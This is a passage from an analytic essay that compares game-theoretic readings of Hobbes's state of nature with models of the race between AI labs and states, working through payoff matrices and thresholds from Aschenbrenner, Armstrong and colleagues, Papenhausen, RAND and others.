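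Schaefer and Sohn raise the serious objection that Moehler's model, an assurance game, has a peaceful equilibrium as well as a violent one. Hobbes claims to show that people without a government will be at war, and Schaefer and Sohn argue that the assurance game gives no reason to expect this.

They add that the assurance game leads to war only if neither player knows what the other has chosen. Real neighbours can talk, send signals or move one after the other. If one farmer visibly lays down his weapons, the second gets 4 from peace and 3 from a raid, so he keeps the peace. If the first farmer knows his neighbour's preferences, he can foresee this and safely disarm first. Schaefer and Sohn cite laboratory experiments in which players who could communicate nearly always reached the outcome that was best for both.

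Hobbes answers part of this objection by defining war as a lack of assurance, whether or not anyone fights. Two farmers who keep weapons by the bed for fear of each other are at war in this sense, even if neither attacks all year. But Hobbes still needs to explain why they lack assurance. If both prefer peace and each knows that the other does, they should be able to reassure each other. The obvious explanation is that they don't know each other's preferences.

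### Attack as a reply to uncertainty

Chung (2015) models this uncertainty in *Hobbes's State of Nature*. Some people are moderates and others are dominators, and nobody can tell which kind he is facing. Chung argues that Hobbes saw uncertainty, rather than selfishness, as the main cause of conflict. According to Schaefer and Sohn, Chung derives universal war either from a substantial number of dominators or from people placing an extremely high value on their own lives.

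The farmers illustrate both. Dominators always raid, so if they make up 40 per cent of the population, the chance of a peaceful neighbour is at most 60 per cent. That is below the threshold of two-thirds, so moderates should raid too. Suppose instead that only 2 per cent are dominators, but a sleeping farmer who is raided dies, for a payoff of −98 instead of −2. The threshold rises to 98/99, or about 99 per cent. The chance of a peaceful neighbour is at most 98 per cent, so moderates should again raid.

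Chung concludes, in words that Schaefer and Sohn quote, that a pre-emptive attack is "the dominant strategy for everybody", but for moderates it is not dominant in the sense used for a prisoner's dilemma. In both examples a moderate should raid whatever other moderates do, because the dominators alone make the risk too high. But if he knew that his neighbour would stay at home, he would do better to stay at home too, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma would still raid. A good way of recognising dominators could therefore bring peace between moderates in Chung's examples, though it would not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

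Schaefer and Sohn accept that Hobbes's people value life highly, but not that they value it without limit. Hobbes wrote elsewhere that suffering can lead men to "number death among the goods". If the value of life has a limit, Chung's argument works only if there is more than a tiny share of dominators. Schaefer and Sohn also discuss a computer simulation by Peter Vanderschraaf in which people learn from experience. Peace usually survives in the simulation if there are no dominators, but even a very small share of them gradually drives everyone to attack.

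Schaefer and Sohn's own model starts with material payoffs in the order of a prisoner's dilemma: 3 for attacking alone, 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for restraint alone. People also care about how they compare with others. A moderate who gets m while the other person gets m′ values the result at

m − α|m − m′|,

where α, his modesty, measures how much he dislikes inequality in either direction. (Dominators have a negative α and enjoy being ahead.) For a moderate this gives R = 2, T = 3 − 3α, P = 1 and S = −3α. He prefers mutual restraint to attacking alone only if α is more than 1/3. Putting these payoffs into the formula for the belief threshold gives

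(1 + 3α) / 6α.

A person with α = 0.5 has to be at least 83 per cent sure of his neighbour, and a person with α = 1 at least 67 per cent sure. The figure stays above 50 per cent however modest the person is.

Suppose that modesty is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. Everyone knows this, but nobody can see how modest his neighbour is. Peace then unravels as people think the situation through:

1. One person in six has an α below 1/3 and will attack whatever happens, so at most 83 per cent will hold back.
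2. Anyone with an α below 0.5 needs more than 83 per cent, so these people attack too. That leaves at most 62.5 per cent.
3. Even the most modest person needs 67 per cent, so nobody holds back.

People can reason their way through all of this before anyone has met an aggressor. If they could see each other's modesty, the roughly 69 per cent of pairs in which both people prefer peace could keep it. Schaefer and Sohn prove that with an even spread up to 1, any share of people below 1/3, however small, is enough to destroy all cooperation.

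But the result depends on how modest the rest of the population is, as Schaefer and Sohn recognise. If modesty is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2, about 7 per cent of people will still attack whatever happens. This time the unravelling stops when five people in six are still holding back. None of them needs more than an 83 per cent chance of a peaceful neighbour to hold back, and that is the chance they have. Full war is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. A few aggressive people make universal war unavoidable only if there are too few very peaceable ones.

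Schaefer and Sohn say their model does not need dominators, because the people who start the unravelling take no pleasure in being ahead. They simply do not dislike inequality enough to give up a material gain. This is a fair point about motives, but these people still prefer attacking alone to mutual peace, so attack is dominant for them. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that without such people their model also has a peaceful equilibrium. Their argument therefore still assumes T > R, though only for some people. The rest prefer peace but attack because they foresee the unravelling.

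### Several games in the same natural condition

Some writers conclude that no single game fits Hobbes. Dodds and Shoemaker (2002), in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, argue that dominators have prisoner's dilemma preferences and moderates have assurance game preferences. When a dominator meets a moderate, they play the mixed game described earlier, which Dodds and Shoemaker call an assurance dilemma.

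Eggers agrees, but thinks this does not explain where the fear comes from. He traces it to competition for goods, which he divides by how badly people need them. Suppose two moderates want something that neither needs to survive. Each would most like to take it unopposed (T), then for both to leave it (R), then to let the other have it (S), and would least like to fight (P). This is the game of chicken. Even moderates prefer taking the thing alone to mutual restraint, but taking it is not dominant, because each would rather give it up than fight. Eggers expects them to avoid a fight even if nobody ends up with the thing.

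The case mentioned earlier, where both people need the same indivisible thing to stay alive, is different. Eggers calls this a zero-sum game. Trying to take the thing is each person's best choice whatever the other does, but the situation is still not a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint would kill both and fighting gives each a chance of surviving.

Eggers does not claim that life in the natural condition is always this desperate. Hobbes's argument needs only local or occasional shortages, and these tend to spread, because people who expect to lose their crops plant less and more of them run short. Moderates who foresee this may attack even a peaceful neighbour to build up enough stores that they never have to fight for their lives. Eggers suggests that this may be why so many readers have seen a prisoner's dilemma in Hobbes. A moderate who attacks for this reason behaves just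 like someone whose dominant strategy is to attack, but unlike a dominator, he would no longer have a reason to attack if his food supply were secure.

Hobbes therefore says too little to establish either model. He describes some people for whom attack is dominant and others who would rather live in peace if they could be safe, so the premise T > R is true of some of his people, but he never says that it is true of all. He clearly believes that both kinds will attack. Whether the moderates are right to attack depends, as Eggers points out, on probabilities and payoffs that Hobbes does not give: how many neighbours are dominators, how much worse it is to be surprised than to fight, and how much a man loses by attacking someone who would have left him alone.

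## The argument that racing dominates for AI developers

Hobbes never says that a peaceable man would attack a neighbour who was sure to leave him alone, but people who want to win the AI race are more explicit about what they would gain by winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, argues in *The free world must prevail* (2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that whoever first has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will dominate everyone who lacks it. He calls the hope of a safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful", because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to.

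President Trump gave a much shorter version of this argument in September 2026. When a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States is ahead of China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

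### Six premises

In the same form as the Hobbesian argument, the argument for racing is:

1. Racing while a rival holds back pays more than mutual restraint, because it wins a decisive lead (T > R).
2. Holding back while a rival races is worse than a race between the two, because the rival wins that lead (P > S).
3. Mutual restraint is better for both than a race (R > P).
4. The players rank the outcomes alike.
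5. Nobody enforces agreements to hold back.
6. The race happens only once, because whoever wins it stays ahead.

Aschenbrenner supports T > R with a comparison to nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other by secretly building a few more. An agreement to keep no warheads at all would have been much less stable, because the first country to rearm would have had a huge advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to hold back on AI would be similarly unstable if a lead of a few months were decisive. Gauthier thought prudent nations would keep a disarmament pact if the other side could detect cheating and rearm, but on Aschenbrenner's view the other side might detect the cheating and still not have time to catch up.

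P > S is easier to defend, and many statements of the argument support only that premise. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". His reason is that neither wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But a company that would slow down given that assurance is in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

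The same problem affects the case for national racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct from its supporters. It assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. If racing were dominant, the last assumption would be unnecessary, because a nation should race even if its rival had no plans to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it because without such a rival there would be no urgent need to race. People who need this assumption are reasoning as though they were in an assurance game, even if they call it something else.

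### An early formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

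A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it. If another team's AI succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that all n teams choose the same s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

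se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and enmity reduced to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

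These levels form an equilibrium, which does not require a dominant strategy. In the example with two teams and µ = e = 1, a team does better with a safety level of 0.9 than with complete safety, whatever the other team does. This holds even against a completely safe rival, as T > R requires, but no single level is always best. The best reply to complete safety is about 0.82, and the best reply to 0.5 is 0.5. The result is still a dilemma, because each team expects a payoff of 0.25 in equilibrium and would expect 0.5 if both were completely safe.

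Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know one another's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. A bigger lead allows more caution. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument about countries. A country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to make its AI safe, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. He therefore wants the United States to race now, partly so that it can slow down later.

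### Where the comparison with Hobbes breaks down

The two arguments match up as follows:

| Hobbes's natural condition | The AI race |
|---|---|
| A person | A lab or a state |
| Anticipation | Racing |
| Conquest | A decisive lead over the rival |
| No common power | No enforceable rules on AI development |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough "to achieve complete world domination". This is very close to Hobbes's advice to master others until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. But *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing don't usually use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", for example. That is a weaker claim, since a country can have the strongest army in the world and still have good reason to fear its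 neighbours.

The match is also poor for labs in the same country, because they already have a government above them. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the United States could fine either for breaking a rule about how fast to develop AI. Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner’s dilemma* (2026) summarises an argument by the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port that parties who cannot enforce an agreement themselves may turn to an outside authority. Port notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said the state could play this role, but he thinks American politics is stuck in a similar dilemma.

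Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes a Congress that is divided over AI rules and has done little about them, and a president who wants minimal regulation to stay ahead of China. American labs therefore already have a sovereign, but it has so far chosen not to restrain them. This is very different from Hobbes's problem, in which people who cannot trust one another must create a sovereign. The United States and China, however, have no government above them both, so they are much more like Hobbes's kings, with their weapons pointed at each other. Their rivalry is one reason the American government leaves its labs alone.

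Racing also differs from anticipation because it does not by itself subdue the rival. Someone who has mastered his neighbour no longer has to fear him, but a country that gets ahead in AI still faces a rival with engineers, data centres and missiles. The lead protects the country only if the country can use it to gain power over the rival, and the rival has strong reason to act before that happens. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, because a country that is falling behind will have only a limited time to destroy the leader's computers.

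Bombing a rival's data centre is much closer to what Hobbes meant by anticipation than racing is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for preventing a race, called mutual assured AI malfunction. To deter one another from building superintelligence, states would threaten sabotage, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether this would be wise, since a state that wrongly believed a rival was cheating could start a war.

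Hobbes recommends attack because it makes the attacker safer. He admits that an invader may be invaded in turn, but the conquest itself doesn't endanger his invader, whereas an AI developer may be in danger from winning the race. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the extreme view that it doesn't matter who wins a race to superintelligence, because everybody would die. Far less pessimistic people, including Aschenbrenner, can agree that racing carries some danger for the racer. Aschenbrenner thinks the risks are greatest in a close race.

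### Labs, states and kinds of restraint

The first two premises are mostly about states. If a country falls far enough behind, a rival might conquer it, whereas a lab that falls behind loses money. That loss can still matter a great deal to the lab. Martin points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. But these are commercial reasons to race, and supporting them requires commercial evidence. Knowing what superintelligence would do to the balance of nuclear power doesn't help determine whether a company would rather win customers from a cautious competitor or have both of them slow down.

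The choice of players also affects what counts as restraint. If all the American labs agreed to slow down, they would be showing restraint towards one another, but Leavy thinks this would help China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who take the opposite view, that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China and keep their own country ahead. If they are right, the labs could hold back among themselves while their country kept racing.

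Restraint can mean a pause, a slower pace or more work on safety, and the payoffs differ in each case. If one country stops and the other continues for years, the one that stopped will fall behind, so P > S is very plausible. Martin thinks people in the industry consider an indefinite pause impractical because they believe someone will eventually build the technology. They hope a slower pace will leave enough time to make it safe. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, under which superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. If one country cheated, the other would lose far less by finding out in the first month than in the fifth year, so whether P > S depends on how soon it could detect the cheating.

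Extra safety work may reduce a developer's expected payoff even less. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, suppose both teams are at the equilibrium safety level of 0.5 and one raises its level to 0.6. Its expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.243, a loss of about 3 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent. The careful team still loses slightly, but the disadvantage of holding back is a much weaker excuse for refusing a small precaution than for refusing to stop.

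Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing to AGI only if the wish to get there before others is the main reason for what it does about frontier AI. They did not think such a race had begun when they wrote in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. Someone who counts any hurried attempt to build better AI as racing could accept these facts and still think the race was well under way.

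### How much the winner gets

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that supporters of racing are in a prisoner's dilemma. They then change the payoffs one at a time:

| Step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Add the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Tie between T and R |
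| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

They lower P from 2 to 1 because a race would make several catastrophes more likely. Developers might lose control of their AI, or someone might use it to seize power. A country that expected to lose might start a war. Society might also break down under one disruption after another, or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they could no longer take it back. Solving the alignment problem, which means learning how to make AI do what its developers intend, would remove only the first of these dangers.

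A race would also leave less time for that research. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, and to use it in their work, before the next one replaces it. Laws and treaties are even harder to speed up. All this makes a race worse, but P is still above S and T is still above R, so the case for dominance is unchanged.

The argument about T is more important because it bears directly on whether T > R. Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two in AI, or perhaps only a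 few months, would be just as decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead of a few months would let a country dominate its rivals. AI may improve in many small steps, none large enough to defeat a rival one step behind. In their example, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength may also depend more on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, than on slightly better AI, and progress in robotics has been slow.

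A large lead would also be hard to keep. It may be easier to catch up than to push ahead, partly because a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one. A rival government could also steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. A country that could not catch up by stealing the model might turn to sabotage or bombing.

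Aschenbrenner agrees about theft, and expects China to steal the leading labs' methods unless the labs improve their security very soon. He treats this as a reason to guard the labs better, but until that happens, it is also a reason to think that racing alone would win less than he hopes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

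Supporters of racing could reply that AI will soon do AI research itself, so a small lead would quickly become a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that in such a rapid takeoff the leader would be more likely to lose control of its own systems, and then nobody would win. If that danger is large, it is a good reason to lower T. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to rule out a decisive lead, but they conclude that it is less likely than supporters think, and that the expected benefit of racing alone is "modestly" lower.

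### A tie between racing and restraint

With T lowered to 3, the matrix looks like this. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other shows restraint | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is now only weakly dominant in this table. It ties with restraint if the rival is restrained (left column) and is better by one unit if the rival races (right column). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are therefore right that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy" in the strict sense, which would require it to be better in both columns.

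If q is the probability that the other side holds back, racing is better on average by 1 − q. A player should therefore race unless certain that the other will hold back, in which case the two choices are equally good. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, but any doubt would upset it.

Small changes to the prize matter too. If T were 3.01, racing would be strictly dominant again. If it were 2.99, the players would be in an assurance game, but each would still have to be about 99 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers only express rankings, so the tie between T and R is hard to defend. It means that a player is exactly indifferent between winning the race and mutual restraint, and no argument that the prize is "modestly" smaller can establish that. A modestly smaller prize could just as well leave T at 3.5, and racing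 would still be strictly dominant.

In their final matrix they raise R to 5, because states that cooperate can reduce the risks of AI together and because deterrence could give them more time. This makes a much bigger difference, since holding back is now the better choice for a player who is only a little more than one-third sure that the other will hold back too. But part of the increase comes from agreements that states would first have to make, check and enforce. To that extent the matrix describes the situation after states have found a substitute for the missing sovereign, and supporters of racing can accept it while denying that states will ever find one.

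Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against a rival who is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and add that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race. That may well be true, but a one-shot game cannot represent this effect, so their argument for cooperation is stronger than the matrices that illustrate it.

### Those who would rather race

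Some people reject the third premise, R > P. They think a race is better than mutual restraint, so for them the game is deadlock. One reason is that AI could do a great deal of good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention cures for diseases, slower ageing and much faster economic growth. If those benefits are large, people lose a great deal every year that all countries hold back. Someone may also believe that a slowdown would do little for safety, because safety researchers need more capable systems to study and to help with their work. Anyone who holds both beliefs has little reason to prefer mutual restraint.

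Trump's remarks in September 2026 come close to this position. He said that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", and suggested that winning would help with whatever risks there are. He allowed that some regulation was necessary, and he was talking about the danger of falling behind China. He did not say whether he would reject a slowdown that China was certain to observe, which is the choice that distinguishes deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma.

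A country that is confident of winning can have the same ranking without being especially optimistic about AI. Suppose it values winning at 4, losing at 0 and mutual restraint at 3, and ignores the dangers of the race. It will prefer a race to mutual restraint if it thinks its chance of winning is above 75 per cent. A rival that agrees about the odds expects less than 1 from a race and would much rather both held back. The first country is then in a deadlock and its rival in a prisoner's dilemma, contrary to the fourth premise. If each is 80 per cent sure that it will win, both will refuse to slow down, although at least one of them must be too confident.

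For companies, the ranking may depend on the size of the market. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size in their model. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, so they may be happy to race. In larger markets, firms still race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. An enforceable agreement to stop could appeal to these firms, while firms in smaller markets might see it as a threat to their profits.

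## When a shared catastrophe removes the dominance of racing

A developer that wins the race may lose control of its own AI, and the disaster would harm the winner as well as its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as a danger of racing, but in their matrices it lowers only P. A developer racing alone could also lose control, which would lower T. If that danger is large enough, T falls below R, and racing is no longer dominant even for someone who thinks the winner would take everything.

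*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026) calculates how large the danger has to be before racing stops being dominant. Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, wrote the LessWrong post partly in reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is a bad model for AGI. Ash's reason was that a country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, but people who fear AGI think that building it is the same as firing it. A country that held back therefore couldn't retaliate if its rival succeeded. Ash thought deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

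### How dangerous winning has to be

Papenhausen's game has two equal players, who each either build superintelligence or don't. If neither builds it, nothing happens, which is worth 0. A player who builds it first and keeps control of it gains W, and the loser gets −W. With probability p the winner loses control, and then both players get −D, where D stands for doom. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, so what they might win and what they might lose to each other cancel out, and only the danger remains. The four payoffs are:

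- T = (1 − p)W − pD
- R = 0
- P = −pD
- S = −(1 − p)W − pD

Racing alone beats mutual restraint if T is above 0, which means that (1 − p)W has to be greater than pD. Solving for p gives

p < W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and an assurance game above it, where racing is still the best reply to a racing rival because P exceeds S by (1 − p)W. A player who holds back while the other races faces the same chance of catastrophe and gives up the chance of winning, so the term −pD appears in both payoffs and cancels. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this cancellation to the whole decision to race. In Papenhausen's model, the term does not cancel when the rival holds back, because a player who also holds back then escapes the danger altogether.

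Suppose W = 1 and D = 9, so doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 1/10. At a 5 per cent chance of doom, racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is better than nothing happening. At 20 per cent, it is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. The last column below applies the belief threshold from the discussion of Hobbes, which in this model simplifies to (1 − p)W / pD.

| Chance of doom | T | R | P | S | Game | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
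|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Restraint never pays |
| 11 per cent | −0.1 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.88 | Assurance game | 90 per cent |
| 20 per cent | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Assurance game | 44 per cent |
| 50 per cent | −4 | 0 | −4.5 | −5 | Assurance game | 11 per cent |

Papenhausen concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence would need no enforcement once each side was sure that the other would comply. That is true anywhere above the threshold, but just above it each side has to be very sure. At 11 per cent, a player who thought there was one chance in five that the rival was cheating should race, just as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 per cent, the same player should hold back, and should do so even if it saw only a small chance that the rival was holding back too.

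Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good. Papenhausen thinks that treating doom as nine times as bad as winning is good is conservative, because doom means that people permanently lose control of the future and probably die out. Papenhausen also finds a ratio of 99 plausible, which would lower the threshold to 1 per cent.

One reader of the post objected that W could be as large as D. Whoever controls a superintelligence might shape the whole future according to their own values, and someone who cares about that as much as about survival would accept a high risk to get it. The reader added that an individual leader who builds superintelligence quickly might live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen doubted that government officials think about this but conceded that the heads of AI companies might. If so, the head of a lab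 and the government above it could agree on the chance of doom but face different games because their payoffs differ.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Papenhausen assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. Dropping this assumption doesn't change the threshold, which depends on comparing racing alone with mutual restraint, because a player loses to no one in either case. But if the payoff for losing is −0.2 instead of −1, both players prefer a race to mutual restraint when the chance of doom is below about 4 per cent, and the game is deadlock. If the payoff is −5, the type of game is the same as with −1 at every level of danger.

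The fear of losing greatly increases the trust that restraint requires, although Papenhausen writes that "nothing much interesting happens" here. At a 20 per cent chance of doom, a player who would lose 5 has to be 71 per cent sure that the rival will show restraint, compared with 44 per cent before. Ash was therefore wrong that this fear makes racing dominant above the threshold, but it can still be a good reason to race against a rival whom nobody trusts.

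Unequal chances of winning can again give a confident favourite the payoffs of a deadlock and its rival those of a prisoner's dilemma. If one player in the 5 per cent case has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first, a race is worth 0.12 to that player and −1.02 to the other.

Another assumption is that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence can stop any later one. If the loser also finishes its AI, and each AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of escaping control and causing doom, the chance that at least one does so is 36 per cent. P then falls to −3.24, below S at −2.6, so restraint is the better choice even against a racing rival. With W = 1 and D = 9, racing still dominates when the risk per AI is below 10 per cent, but restraint dominates above about 11 per cent, and the game is an assurance game only between those values. In a reply to another reader,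 Papenhausen accepted that restraint could dominate at high levels of danger, and noted that the boundary depends on how likely the loser's AI is to cause doom.

The most doubtful assumption seems to be that p is the same however many players race. Aschenbrenner thinks a close race is the most dangerous kind, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. A developer with no rival could presumably take its time. Suppose that the chance of doom is 5 per cent if one player races and 20 per cent if both do:

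| | Other shows restraint | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| Race | 0.5, −1.4 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If a shared catastrophe makes mutual racing (P) worse than restraint against a rival who races (S), but racing against a restrained rival (T) is still better than mutual restraint (R), the game is chicken. Racing is then not dominant, but mutual restraint is not stable either, because each developer would gain by racing while the other held back. Showing that R is above T requires evidence that racing is dangerous even when only one developer does it. Evidence that a close race is dangerous shows only that P is low.

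The payoff from mutual restraint, R, may not be 0 either. If a pause means going without new medicines and economic growth, R is negative. At R = −0.5, racing dominates up to a 15 per cent chance of doom, compared with 10 per cent at R = 0. If developers would use the pause to make AI safer, R is positive and the threshold falls below 10 per cent.

### Two countries and two speeds

Papenhausen's players can choose not to build superintelligence. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025), one of two countries is certain to develop AGI whatever they do. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Restraint in this model therefore means keeping to the baseline pace.

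The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the second receives B. Both numbers are positive, because the second country can adopt the technology too. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. When either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and the danger of a war between great powers. On average the payoffs are:

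- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Accelerating is dominant exactly when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The first bracket is how much accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, and the second is how much better it is to be first than second. If c is larger than their product, the countries are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

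For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The left side is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. With a cost of 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, and both countries accelerate. With a cost of 3, the payoffs are 5, 6, 3 and 1, and a country should keep to the baseline pace if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a contest between the benefits of being first and the risks of accelerating. Read loosely, that makes restraint sound harder than it is in their model. In the example, being first is worth 8 more than being second, but any cost above 2 stops accelerating from being dominant. Since 0.5 − x is always less than a half, a cost equal to half the first mover's advantage would be enough for any value of x. A country that would probably lose if both accelerated has even less reason to accelerate, though a symmetric model cannot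 represent this asymmetry.

The condition also depends on acceleration increasing a country's expected prize. Abraham and colleagues mention that hasty development might cause small accidents and a public backlash, which their model excludes. They also mention that the second country might gain more than the first by learning from the first's work, which they expect to change the game. If either effect were strong enough that accelerating reduced a country's expected prize, the left side would be negative and restraint would dominate.

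The model also assumes that both countries see the same costs and benefits. If one puts c at 1 and the other puts it at 3, the first will accelerate whatever the other does, and the second will accelerate too if it knows this. A government that wants restraint therefore has to know both how large the danger is and how large its rival thinks it is. Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the United States and China to share information about risk and verify each other's commitments, but verification would help only once both countries thought c was large enough to hold back if the other did.

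*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts with the same two countries in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI.

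### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call an assurance game between states a trust dilemma. They adopt two premises from people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and care above all about their survival. If so, they argue, a rival that was falling behind would have reason to attack before the leader finished. An AI powerful enough to defeat a great power could also threaten the state that built it, and the few people controlling it could overthrow their own government. Under these premises, states should therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to.

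Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the restrained state and the 0 to the racing one, but their text requires the reverse.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 11 per cent. They infer that verification "could be far from perfect" and still make an agreement possible.

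Their own example of a state on the verge of building superintelligence is much less encouraging. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not. It regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, because China would either lose control or put the United States at its mercy. It therefore builds, although it thinks China will probably hold back. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example is still an assurance game, because the United States would not build if it were certain of Chinese restraint. But the required confidence has risen from 11 per cent to 90 per cent, mostly because holding back while the other side builds is now as bad as extinction, and building while the other side holds back is fairly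 safe.

### Leaders, laggards and a pause

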